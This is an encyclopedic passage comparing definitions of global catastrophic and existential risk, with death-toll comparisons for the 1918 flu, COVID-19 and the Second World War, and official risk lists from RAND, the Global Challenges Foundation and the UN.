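| Kemp and others, 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | The death of at least 25% of humanity, with severe disruption of systems such as food |
| US Act of 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | Failure of critical infrastructure, or "significant harm to human civilization" |

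The flu pandemic of 1918 killed at most 100 million people, about 5 per cent of those then alive. That is below even the 10 per cent threshold, although Bostrom and Ćirković had counted the pandemic as a global catastrophe. COVID-19 killed perhaps 20 million, about a quarter of 1 per cent. The other test, whether an event changes humanity's course, is much looser. The Second World War killed only about 3 per cent of humanity, but few historians would deny that it changed the world's course.

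Official lists differ as well. RAND included pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Global Challenges Foundation's five risks for 2026 are climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions, and asteroids. The United Nations briefing focuses more on how a hazard might escalate. *What could go wrong?* lists high uncertainty, a loss of trust, and an ability to get past the usual emergency responses among the warning signs.

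Other researchers have narrowed the subject to extinction. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh judged the potential for human extinction to be low from asteroids, eruptions and space weather, and much more uncertain from nuclear war, climate change, biological agents and AI. Beard and his co-editors suggest it might be best to treat extinction risk and existential risk separately. RAND took existential risk to mean the risk of human extinction.

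These narrower definitions avoid most of the objections to techno-utopianism. Under Sundaram and Mani's definition, a peaceful society that never left the Earth would not be a disaster. But a permanent worldwide tyranny would not be an existential disaster if its people survived and its institutions kept working.
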